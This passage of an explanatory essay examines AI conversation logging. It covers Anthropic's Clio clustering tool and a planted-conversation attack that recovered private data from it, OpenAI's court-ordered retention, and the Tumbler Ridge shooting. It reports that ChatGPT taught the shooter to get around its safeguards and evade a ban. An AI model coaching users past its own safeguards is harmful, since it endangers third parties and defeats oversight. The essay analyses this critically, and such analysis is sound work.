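3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes every group whose summary gives away something private.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from "writing assistance" down to "assistance writing a dark comedy".

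To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio sorted them into the right broad categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, since people wander between subjects. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, the final summaries contained no private information. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

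Clio cannot find one dangerous person, because a single user who asks for a poison recipe does not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot detect a lone case of extreme misuse or establish what a user intends.

Anthropic therefore runs Clio differently to look for rule-breaking. It turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can link the results to individual accounts. The reassuring privacy result applies to the research version, not to these safety runs. One such run found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio has also revealed the classifiers' mistakes, such as flagging résumé advice and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters.

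Even the research version may leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in the data of a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted. Anthropic, which has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, let outside researchers use it in a pilot in August 2026 and commissioned an independent audit, in which the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, might plant conversations and then read the results.

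### The chats that OpenAI had to keep

A court can order a company to keep conversations that it has promised to delete. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers suspected that some users had obtained copies of their articles from ChatGPT and then deleted the conversations. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

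OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order in a lawsuit required it to keep those from free and personal paid accounts. Almost none of these users had anything to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June 2025. The company's general duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep the chats it had already saved.

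The parties then argued over who could read the logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories suggests that removing names gives limited protection.

The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. Anthropic's critics could cite this as a practical reason to resist the 30-day rule, because a court could order Anthropic not to delete the questions it keeps under that rule.

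### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting based on unnamed sources. In June 2025 the shooter described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged them. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. The company decided against it and closed her account.

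OpenAI said that it refers a user to the police only if there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that it had seen no such risk. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) adds that the company tries not to report users too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. After the shooting, OpenAI gave the police information about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

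She had also opened a second account. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI found it only after the police had published her name. Its systems had therefore missed the kind of link between accounts that logs are supposed to reveal. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company promised to detect banned users who return, give priority to the most dangerous ones, strengthen its procedures for contacting police and set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

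Much worse details came out in September, after Mark Follman, a journalist at the American magazine *Mother Jones*, obtained some of the conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) says that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards, and *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) says that its tips included ways to avoid another ban. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes it as telling her, "You can still be twisted," and "Just be clever about it." A model that tends to please its user in this way can undermine the monitoring meant to protect everyone else.

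OpenAI already faced several lawsuits over the shooting when British Columbia sued it in California that month, alleging that the company failed to warn the police. The province also claims that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has tested these claims yet.

Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Castanet notes that police had already visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns. A warning about violent fantasies might have led them to look for guns, or they might only have added it to their records.

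### How many reports would be right?

If OpenAI reported more people to the police, most of the extra reports would probably be mistaken, because so few users are planning attacks. Most questions a classifier flags are harmless for the same reason. Suppose that one in 10 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 120 people, is planning a serious attack. Suppose also that reviewers would report all 120, but would wrongly report one in 100,000 of the other users. Police would receive about 12,000 mistaken reports, and only about one report in 100 would concern a real plan.

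These numbers are invented, and reviewers who can read months of conversation should judge more accurately than those who see a single alarming message, because a novelist's violent scenes and a teenager's plans look more different over time. This is a strong argument for keeping logs. But mistaken reports do harm. Some of the 12,000 people would be novelists, and others would be frightened or ill people for whom armed officers at the door are a danger.

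A lower threshold for reporting to police might still be right for someone the company has already judged dangerous enough to ban. A ban protects the company's service, but it may leave the person free to act when the company can no longer see what they ask.

### Who watches, and who else gets the records

Logs also make companies accountable. If every copy of the Tumbler Ridge conversations had disappeared, nobody could have checked OpenAI's description of them. Publishers need records to show that a chatbot copies their articles, and injured users need them to show what it advised.

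The obvious objection is that all of this is surveillance by a private company. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight" (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Anthropic writes that AI providers will increasingly see threats that governments cannot, and that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" to Claude. It regards this as useful for defence, but an engineer with an unpatented idea, or a dissident whose government obtains the same kind of access, has reason to disagree.

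The provider does not always hold the only copy of a user's questions, so a user who reads its retention policy may still not know who has them. Anthropic says that resellers of access to American models often save their customers' conversations without permission and sell them. It also accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its replies as training data. Those conversations included the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people.

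### Do people ask differently when someone keeps a record?

The clearest evidence of how monitoring affects ordinary people predates chatbots. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the American government monitored. Reading about terrorism is legal, so many of the people who stopped were presumably harmless. A company's 30-day log may worry such people less than government surveillance did.

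Evidence about chatbots comes mostly from people with unusual reasons for caution. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that regulated businesses hesitated to give Fable 5 sensitive work while Anthropic kept the records. One of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports, though perhaps more to hide them from the reports' readers than from Anthropic. Other users in Anthropic's report split up their requests or moved to services that kept no records. Monitoring can therefore lead the people it is most important to catch to hide what they are doing.

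Neither group reveals much about someone who wants to ask about an abortion, a debt or a violent thought. A company could test whether knowing about the logs changes what people ask. It could tell a random selection of users exactly how long it keeps their questions and who may read them, then use its logs to compare what they ask with what everyone else asks.
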